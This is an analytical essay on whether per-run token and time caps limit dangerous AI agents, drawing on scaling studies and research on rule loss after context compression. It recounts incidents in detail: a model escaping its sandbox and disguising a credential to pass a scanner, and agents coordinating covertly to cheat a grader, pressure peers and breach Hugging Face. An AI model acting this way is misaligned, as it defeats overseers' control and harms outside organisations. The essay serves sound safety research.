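These plateaus are compatible with the steady gains on cyber ranges. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models at each level of token use, so a plateau might partly reflect which models used the most tokens. UK AISI gave the same model increasingly large budgets, which tests the effect of a cap more directly. Also, many of Ruiloba Portilla's tests were sets of questions, whereas a cyber range requires an agent to complete a long series of steps. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the budget at which extra tokens stop helping has generally grown over time.

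A per-run cap takes away less ability if users can try again. When McFadyen and colleagues replaced one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, the average model did better on all five tests. On the academic questions, the share solved rose from 42 percent to 61 percent. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) likewise found that agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but that the later gains were smaller than those from repeated fresh attempts.

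However, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so a real user would need a way to recognize the right answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that difficulty picking out the right answer limited the benefit of extra attempts. A hacker can often see whether an exploit works, so this difficulty would protect least against hacking, the kind of attack that caps might otherwise prevent.

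Retries may help less as models improve. On the mathematics test, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test had only twelve problems. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, offers an explanation. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between attempts, so if the cap is well below that number, trying again rarely helps.

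That explanation applies when each attempt starts fresh. A user could also have each run write notes for the next, spreading the computation for one task over several runs. According to *Stateless Language Agents*, the challenge is to keep useful evidence while selecting what each agent needs for its next decision. As agents get better at this, a per-run cap will prevent less unless there is also a cap on the total across runs.

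### How a fixed cap ages

A fixed cap limits ability less as newer models need fewer tokens, and UK AISI measured this almost directly. It held the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a shorter doubling time of 3.6 months for mostly software tasks.

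The table shows how long different caps would stay effective. It uses UK AISI's estimates of the time horizon at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens and assumes a power law connects them. The last two columns give the time until a newer model running under the cap can match what the best models in the institute's July estimate could do with 50 million tokens.

| Cap per task | Time horizon under the cap | Cap lasts, if horizons double every 4.7 months | Cap lasts, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
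|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1.1 hours | 17 months | 13 months |
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10 million | 4.9 hours | 7 months | 5 months |
| 25 million | 8.9 hours | 3 months | 2 months |

The slower rate is probably the better guide to a fixed cap on tokens, because METR's horizons can grow partly through models using more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most recent progress has come from models completing longer tasks at about the same fraction of the human cost. A task twice as long would then take about twice as many tokens, so a fixed cap would block that kind of progress. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the 4.7-month trend even with 2.5 million tokens, so the cap may lose its effect sooner than the table suggests.

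These durations all assume that each doubling is equally hard, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR scores each task on 16 features that make work messy, and the average task has 3.2 of them. A capped model might take longer to catch up on messy work such as attacking a defended network.

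In four of six task sets, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on tasks within their ability. But most of the progress under a cap came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more often. If a regulator tightened the cap only enough to offset gains in token efficiency, models running under it would still become more capable.

As models improve, a fixed cap stops blocking today's dangerous tasks and takes away a growing share of what the newest models could do without it. For models released in the year before July 2026, UK AISI found that time horizons grew about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months, the horizon at 50 million would go from 7 times as long to about 20 times as long in a year. The cap would therefore hold back honest users with long projects more and more.

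Caps set in dollars can become outdated even faster, because the price of a given ability keeps falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of AI tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average that left out one extreme group of results gave 27-fold. Wiblin's guess was lower, at a little under tenfold.

A serious cyberattack can be cheap as soon as a model can carry it out. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network the institute has built in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR pays its human testers before bonuses, $168 would buy two or three hours of a skilled person's time. Real attacks would probably cost more, because the network had no active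 defenders and a setup error had given the models extra access.

Suppose a company had capped spending at $17 a run, a tenth of that median cost. If the cost of the attack fell tenfold a year, the cap would stop blocking a typical run after a year. If it fell 27-fold a year, the cap would last about eight months, and at 73-fold, about six. Even at first, the cap would have allowed most of the shorter hacking tasks, because the institute's 50-million-token runs in March cost less than $17 on average.

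This makes a per-run cap most useful for delaying long attacks, perhaps by six months to a year, while defenders fix the flaws that a new model can find. To measure the delay, a company could run each new model on the same dangerous tasks with caps of 1, 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens. Some of the runs should let the model retry or continue from an earlier run's notes, as a real attacker would. The first round could be small, because Jorgensen and colleagues needed just 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens to distinguish successive generations of models. But their method couldn't predict which new tasks a model would solve, so the company would still need some full-length runs. It would also need tasks longer than those in the institute's hacking suite, since Mythos Preview has already solved the longest of them within 2.5 million tokens.

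## Whether longer runs behave worse

A per-run cap might also prevent accidents, but splitting a fixed amount of work into shorter runs helps only if the hazard rate rises as a run goes on.

Companies worried about long sessions before agents were common. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing Chat to five exchanges per session, after users published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model. It raised the limit to six within days, then higher over the following months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct a suicidal user to a hotline, but after many messages give an answer that violated those safeguards.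 Neither company gave failure rates for conversations of different lengths.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives a fuller account of long sessions going wrong. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed.

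Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

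A cap of 30 minutes would have prevented this, unless a second run had picked up the search where the first left off.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It disclosed this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. The scanner checked one action at a time, and according to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

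OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to take fewer unauthorized actions. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them on this skill kept them within bounds for longer. A new monitor reads the whole run and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily, but none of these changes limits how long the model runs.

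Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, which looks minor partly because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It published no rates and made all the changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped.

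### Added exposure and a rising rate

On the day it published that account, OpenAI also connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI released a technical report on the incident in August. The agents had set up an unauthorized message board, and those using more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in it. Models that could work longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and find the board.

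We would expect longer runs to go wrong more often even if the hazard rate never changed, because they have more chances to go wrong. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity never drops below some fixed level above zero, an agent that keeps running will almost surely break it eventually.

Task difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether longer runs cause worse behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents presumably also spend longer on unsolved tasks, so long runs would look worse even if the extra hours did no harm.

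The models' setup also made a large difference. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI replaced the bare setup from the tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. The models' tendency to compromise computers outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. Even if the hazard rate grew in proportion to time, a company would have to split each run into 100 pieces to get the same reduction.

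Differences between tasks can also have the opposite effect and make the hazard rate seem to fall. Suppose half of all runs have a constant hazard rate of 0.5 an hour and the other half a constant 0.05. The average starts at 0.275. After five hours, most of the runs with the higher rate have failed, so the average among those still going has dropped by two thirds, to 0.09, even though the rate didn't change in any single run.

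Researchers have met this problem in measuring how agents fail at tasks, which is different from harm but has much better data. Toby Ord proposed, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a human. By 2026 Ord had instead concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual evidence, success rates on tasks of different lengths, can't settle this. Those success rates fit a falling failure rate, but a constant or rising rate within each task would produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others.

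Running each task several times helps test whether the rate of failure rises during a run. If the rate is constant, four runs of a 15-minute task carry the same total hazard of failure as one run of an hour-long task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Four short runs were therefore less likely to include a failure than one run four times as long, which is consistent with a rising rate. On Zhao's model, dividing a run into four would cut the total hazard of failure by more than half.

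The result depends on the assumption that the first 15 minutes of an hour-long task are no harder than a complete 15-minute task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption on two open models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists the models had to read in the long version.

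If real work is similar, a large assignment is harder from its first minute, and some of the apparent worsening in long runs comes from the size of the assignment rather than the running time. A company that designs a cap to interrupt one large assignment every hour might therefore not make its agent more reliable, though giving the agent ten small assignments instead might.

### Losing early instructions

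A model's context is the text it can use at one time, including its instructions and the record of its work. As a run goes on, the instructions make up a shrinking share of it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models then stop following the instructions.

Twelve models worked on a simulated fault in a web application. Early on, each read a file containing eight rules, such as including an incident number in every response and never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a detailed report that tested all the rules. When extra tool descriptions filled the context, one model, Mistral Large 3, avoided bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for the number would have missed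 the decline.

Gamage tested each length in separate conversations, so the rise in failures from 27 to 67 percent reflects a higher failure rate at that point in a conversation, not more chances to fail along the way. The number of tokens in the context predicted failure, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. But one model, Gemma 4 31B, was nearly immune. The rules were also only about style, and a model might follow a rule against deleting files more reliably than one against bullet points.

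Shen and colleagues used rules with more at stake. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to continue and doesn't repeat the rule. Nobody is trying to trick the agent. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule:

| | Short history | Long history |
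|---|---|---|
| Rule repeated in the current request | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rule only in the earlier conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history made models more likely to break a rule only when the rule was far back, and repeating the rule removed the effect. Four other models, run through their makers' services, broke the distant rule in 9 to 10 percent of cases, and a small model that the researchers ran themselves broke it in 31 percent.

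The loss can be more sudden when software compresses the context. Once the record grows too long, most agent software replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never e-mailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did while the rule was still in the context. After one round of compression, they broke it 30 percent of the time on average, and the worst models up to 59 percent. An automated check on five of the models found that they never broke the rule when the summary included it, but did so 38 percent of the time when the summary left it out.

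Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model used it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7 percent of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Cutting summaries from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 percent. Rules that a model would follow anyway, such as not revealing someone's social security number, survived much better than a company's own policies, which an agent can learn only from its context. Chen also tried reinserting the rule after each compression, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

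Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated the effect of losing a rule from the effects of pressure to finish and the chance to do something forbidden. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated jobs in areas such as e-mail, databases and purchasing. Agents rarely overstepped their authority unless they had both lost the rule and met an opportunity to break it. When both conditions held, they overstepped in 55 percent of runs in the main experiment. In a comparison of summaries, the rate was 87 percent when the summary omitted the limits and zero when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures measure how agents act without them, not how often ordinary summaries omit them.

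This evidence suggests that the hazard rate jumps when compression removes a rule. A per-run cap can prevent the jump by ending each run before the software has to compress anything. But if the next run starts from notes that the last one wrote, those notes are also a summary and can leave out the same rule, in which case the cap has caused the loss earlier than compression could have.

### Drifting from the goal

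An agent can remember its instructions and still drift from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, the models had instructions to maximize profit, while news stories and e-mails from the fund's staff and investors pushed for lower carbon emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0, meaning the agent bought the same kinds of stocks as it had without pressure, to 1, the most it could drift.

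Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the profit goal was stated plainly, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. Telling the agent to ignore everything else reduced drift for every model, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost perfectly on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Agents also became more inclined to copy patterns in their own record as it grew.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted beyond small fluctuations over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

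This second result matters more for a per-run cap because it suggests that the hazard rate doesn't reset if a new run receives the full record of a run that has gone wrong. Since a short summary may leave out the rules and a full record may pass on the bad behavior, the safest restart probably gives the new run the original instructions along with results that somebody has checked.

Drift also doesn't have to keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off over many turns of conversation, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level it settled at. If harm follows drift, the hazard rate would rise early and then stay roughly flat. Shortening runs from ten hours to five would then do little to lower that rate, because most of the rise would happen in the first five hours.

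In at least one experiment, the risk was highest at the start. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agents could take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. About 6.2 percent took the small reward at the first step, and 17.6 percent had taken it by the end. On average, only about 0.7 percent of the agents still waiting took it at each later step.

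That pattern favors long runs, since every restart would repeat the riskiest step. However, the eight models were mostly small or old, and the average combines impulsive models with patient ones. Removing the impulsive agents early makes the rate appear to fall, as in the example of the fast-failing and slow-failing runs. Taking a pretend sweet is also very different from damaging a computer.

### Persisting after the legitimate options run out

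The agents in OpenAI's incidents mostly knew what they were supposed to do but had no allowed way to do it. In one training run in May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using files on the internet without internet access. The agent reasoned at length about other ways to finish, then tried to break into one of the few services it could reach to get online, but failed.

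In such a run, the hazard rate would stay low while the agent still has ordinary methods to try and rise once it has tried them all. The long-running model escaped its sandbox after an hour, and message-board activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks. Both observations fit this pattern, but they come from a few cases chosen because something went wrong. Some agents might instead try a forbidden shortcut first because it is quicker.

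Ying and colleagues found that urgency alone had little effect, but their agents always had a permitted way to finish the task. Their result is therefore little evidence about tasks without one. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment and remove the permitted route partway through some of the runs.

If persistence is the main danger, a cap has to end the attempt, not just split it across several runs. If a second run starts with a note that "all permitted methods have failed", the agent resumes at the point where the first run became dangerous. Without any information from the first run, the agent may repeat the failed methods, but it is less likely to reach the forbidden ones before the second cap. It might be better to let agents report that a task is impossible and reward them for doing so. In OpenAI's training, some agents had received rewards for getting around restrictions, which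 would have taught them to look for a workaround instead of reporting that they were stuck.

### Longer thinking and longer acting

A run can grow longer because the model thinks more before each step or because it takes more steps. Only the steps change anything outside the model, so evidence about longer thinking is weak evidence about long runs.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning made models perform worse. In one, the model had to count two objects while ignoring irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent accurate when it reasoned at length. The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its answers that showed willingness fell from 60 to 47 percent.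 The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of mistakes models make when they work for longer. It distinguishes consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, from inconsistent errors, which vary between attempts. The researchers called the inconsistent share of total error "incoherence" and measured it by running each question at least 30 times.

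Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and, in programming tasks, with the number of actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still more incoherent, although about as accurate. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

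When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Attempts that ran long without a larger budget were a bad sign, so length may often be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. A company could have someone review runs that are unusually long for their type of task, which would be more precise than cutting off every run at the same point.

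More thinking can also make a model harder to manipulate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reports tests of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Many kinds of attack worked less often when the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

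Later work confirmed the benefit but found limits. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same improvement in smaller open models, but more reasoning made them less robust when an attacker could access the reasoning itself. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that already resisted attacks well, so the most vulnerable models would benefit least.

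A cap on total tokens could therefore backfire. An agent short of tokens might think less before each action and follow a malicious instruction it would otherwise have noticed. A cap on the number of actions, or on the time an agent can work without review, avoids this problem.

### The likely shape of the hazard rate

No published study has measured how often a current agent does something harmful in each hour of a long run. The strongest evidence is that the rate jumps after specific events, such as when a summary drops a rule or the permitted methods run out. Evidence that the rate rises steadily with time alone is weaker, because Shen and colleagues found no effect of a long history when the user repeated the rule, and most newer models didn't drift. This fits *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, which describes runs that either go well or derail completely,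 for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

To see how a jump in the hazard rate would affect a cap, suppose the rate on a ten-hour job is 0.002 an hour while the agent has its rules and 0.02 after it loses them. In a single run, a summary leaves out the rules after four hours.

| How the company runs the job | Total hazard | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One run, rules lost after four hours | 0.128 | 12% |
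| Runs of at most four hours, rules restated each time | 0.02 | 2% |
| Runs of at most four hours, but the first run's notes omit the rules | 0.128 | 12% |
| One run, rules restated after every summary | 0.02 | 2% |

The cap works only if each new run gets the rules again, and restating them during one long run works just as well. If each start also adds a hazard of 0.01 because the agent might misunderstand the job, the single run with restated rules is safer, with a hazard of 0.03 compared with 0.05 for three capped runs. The cap has an advantage when restating the rules doesn't help, especially when an agent keeps attempting an impossible task.

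To replace these invented rates with real ones, companies would need to record when each forbidden or blocked action happens, how many runs are still going at that point, and whether the software has just compressed the context. They could then calculate the hazard rate for each period by dividing the number of actions by the total hours of running. If the rate were twice as high in the second half of runs as in the first, about 70 blocked actions would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided that the runs continued after each block. OpenAI's new monitor already follows whole runs, so the company may well have these records.

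To find out why the rate changes, companies would have to run experiments. They could randomly assign agents on the same task to work straight through, be reminded of their rules every hour, or hand over to a fresh run every hour. Some of the tasks should be impossible, and the agents should work in a sandbox with no route to real systems. If restating the rules removed most of the extra violations, a cap on run length would add little. If violations still clustered after hours of failed attempts, a cap would be worth imposing, as long as it ended the attempt.

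## Whether limits on single runs hold when agents share work

A per-run cap ends a job only if no other run or program continues it. One run can pass its notes to the next, many runs can divide a job, or a run can build a program that keeps working after the run ends. In each case, the whole job can use far more computation than the cap allows for one run.

Suppose a job takes 30 million tokens of work and each run is capped at 10 million. If each run uses 1 million tokens to read the last run's notes and write its own, it has 9 million left for new work, so the job takes four runs. In general, the job takes W/(C − h) runs, rounded up, where W is the work in tokens, C is the cap and h is the number of tokens each run uses on notes. Cutting the cap to 2 million tokens raises the number of runs to 30. The work stops only when the cap falls to 1 million, because each run then uses all its tokens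 on notes.

The formula assumes that the notes are good and that the job divides cleanly, so real handovers will often work less well. A total cap of 10 million tokens across all the runs would prevent the agents from finishing the job however they divided it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents shared work on a large scale in July 2026, during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from records of about 1,300 runs and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

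Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs, some with budgets large enough to last for days. It intended each agent to work alone, but the agents all got software packages from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. On the evening of July 8, one agent posted a request for ideas, having decided after at least seven hours that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

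By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for clues about how OpenAI graded the test, so that they could cheat on it.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls assuming that only a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. Software can apply a cap to an agent and its helpers together by making them draw on one budget, but these 1,200 runs had no common parent, so each had its own budget.

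### Handing work to a later run

About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent its notes. The newcomer read them and skipped at least one check that they showed the founder had already made.

This second agent became one of the board's main organizers. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent.

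Ending the founder's run after the handover would have changed little. A cap of less than seven hours might have ended the run before the founder asked for help, but several hours earlier, other agents had started a separate board that the founder didn't know about.

Work also survived much longer gaps. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. An agent had also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept collecting new instructions and sending back results. Ending that agent's run would not have stopped the program, and other agents could have kept directing it.

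### Agents with little budget left

The organizers treated agents near the end of their budgets as a resource. The second agent often assigned a long-running agent to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might crash their runs or ruin their chances on their own tasks. Whatever they learned would stay on the board.

In one case, an agent with little budget left agreed to try to force its own environment to restart. It announced the experiment but never reported back, and the record of its run ends just after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test, so the group learned something useful from the lost run.

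Recruiters sometimes pressured other agents. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead. But agents didn't always put the group's needs first. The agent that had first suggested one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

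Short caps increase the share of running agents that are close to the end of their runs. If runs start at a steady rate and all last ten hours, a tenth of the agents running at any moment are in their last hour, compared with half if all runs last two hours. This is a problem if agents take more risks near the end, because the hazard rate then rises as each run finishes, and splitting a long run into short ones creates more endings.

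Agents also had reasons to volunteer besides a small budget. Other agents persuaded one with a very large budget to end its run early, after it reasoned that its chance of success might already be near zero. Many of the volunteers believed that the grader would reject their work anyway. In ordinary work, where most agents can still succeed, running out of budget may matter much less.

### What the group could do that one agent could not

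Wijk and colleagues judge that the group got several results that a lone agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, an agent normally learns nothing about how OpenAI grades its answer, because its run ends when it submits. On the board, agents left small programs that reported on the grading after their own runs had ended. About a dozen agents offered help with one such attempt, which revealed part of the command that started the grader.

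A longer run would not have given a lone agent this information. Replacing one long run with many short ones could therefore make agents more capable if they can share what they learn. McFadyen and colleagues had already found that ten short runs often solved more than one long run did, even though the short runs shared no information.

The investigators are cautious about how much the cooperation achieved. They did not test what a single agent could do, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By July 13, the group still had no general way to fool the grader, but it didn't need one because the agents could already produce the right answers and OpenAI's grader did not check how they got them.

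The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. That makes their account of the agents' motives less certain than the basic numbers. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

### What happened when the runs ended

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven agents that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which might suggest that a per-run cap would have ended the attack.

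The investigators don't know why the runs ended. They think an outside process probably stopped them, because so many ended together and the agents had not discussed a coming deadline. The runs also came from two batches that started at different times, so a per-run cap would have ended one batch before the other, leaving some agents to receive the others' notes. The July 12 stop was closer to shutting down much of the experiment at once.

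The shutdown may not have caused the whole decline. Wijk and colleagues point out that the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Hugging Face then locked them out on July 13.

Before that, the agents did much more damage. OpenAI's timeline shows them collecting more of Hugging Face's passwords and keys on the afternoon of July 12, entering its private network that night, and copying private source code early the next morning. On July 13, more than 30 hours after the mass stop, they regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. By then, another agent had become an important coordinator. The fall in activity is therefore weak evidence that a cap would work. Because the attack continued, there is fairly good evidence that losing its leaders did not stop the group.

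### Leaving a program behind

*Agent in a Bottle*, an October 2026 study, tested whether an agent can leave behind a program that does its job with little compute. The three tasks were repetitive: finding details such as a product's material in shop listings, judging whether a product matches a shopper's search, and detecting text written by AI. Each task had between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items, and each run was limited to 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. That allowed only about one or two tokens per item, so an agent could not read every item itself and had to write a program or train a small model to do the work.

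The researchers tested ten models twice on each task, for 60 runs in total. They compared the results with how well each model did when it answered 1,000 sampled items one at a time.

In the best results, the programs that Claude Opus 5 built for shopping searches scored about 82 percent as high as Opus 5 itself. They cost $26 on average, compared with an estimated $17,273 for asking Opus 5 about every item. On the product listings, they scored over 95 percent as high for $31 instead of $27,914. At those prices, building the shopping program would be cheaper than asking Opus 5 about each item after about 4,000 items.

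In 48 of the 60 runs, the score was clearly below what the same model achieved by answering directly. The researchers also tried a fixed procedure with no agent. It used the same token budget to have a cheap model label examples, then trained two small models on them. The better of the two small models beat the agents in 31 runs.

The token budget stopped 21 runs, 8 of them before the agents had delivered their answers, although the agents could check how much of the budget was left. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the hard stop, some improved greatly. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, which was higher than the score for its direct answers. But 47 of the 60 results still fell clearly short, so the cap was not the main obstacle for most agents. One agent mistook the first 49 items for the whole job and stopped with almost its entire budget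 unused.

The finished programs almost never called the original model, which matters for rationing. Caps on the model, whether per run or in total, count the tokens spent building a program but not the millions of answers it then produces. An honest company could stretch a small ration by having the strong model build a program once and then keeping the model switched off. The program would also be safer to run than the model, since software that only matches products to searches can't decide to break into another company.

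The same method could get around a ration meant to stop high-volume misuse. A criminal with one capped run might build a program that picks likely fraud victims out of millions of leaked records. Limiting the strongest models might not prevent this, because the fixed recipe used a cheap model. But *Agent in a Bottle* tested only narrow, repetitive tasks, so it gives no reason to think an agent can leave behind a simple program that plans and carries out a complex attack. The program on Hugging Face's servers still needed agents to tell it what to do.

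### Limits on the total and on copies

A cap on the total across all runs would cover shared work that limits on single runs miss. But it would have done little in July if OpenAI had set it high enough for the planned tests, because the agents attacked Hugging Face with budgets OpenAI had already given them. If there were 20,000 runs, the 700 attackers made up only 3.5 percent of them. A cap low enough to stop the attackers would probably have stopped most of the testing too.

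A smaller number of runs could still have helped more than the exposure formula suggests, because that formula assumes that runs are independent. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a dangerous shortcut, and agents that can communicate pass it to everyone:

| Number of runs | Expected runs with the shortcut, if isolated | Expected runs with the shortcut, if they share it |
|---|---|---|
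| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 |

Without sharing, cutting the number of runs tenfold reduces the expected number of agents with the shortcut by a factor of 10. With sharing, it reduces that number by a factor of about 66, because fewer agents can discover the shortcut and fewer can receive it. The assumption that nearly every agent uses the shortcut is plausible, since over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began soon joined it. The investigators also found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so adding more copies of the model did not add independent moral judgment.

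A limit on how many copies could run at once would mainly have slowed the agents, because later runs could still have read the notes of earlier ones. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers about 65 hours after the main board began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If a limit on copies had made the agents four times slower, staff would have had more than four days between the alert and the breach.

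Some decisive steps came from single agents, so running a quarter as many copies might have slowed the attack by much less than a factor of four. The extra time would also have helped only if somebody had used it to act. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop.

### Isolation and clean restarts

Isolating the runs from each other would have changed the most. If each run had its own copy of the software store, the founder's request for ideas would have gone unanswered, and the agents could not have pooled their budgets through the store. But isolation would not have made each agent harmless. In May, an agent looking for a missing file had used a Hugging Face login that someone had left exposed on the internet.

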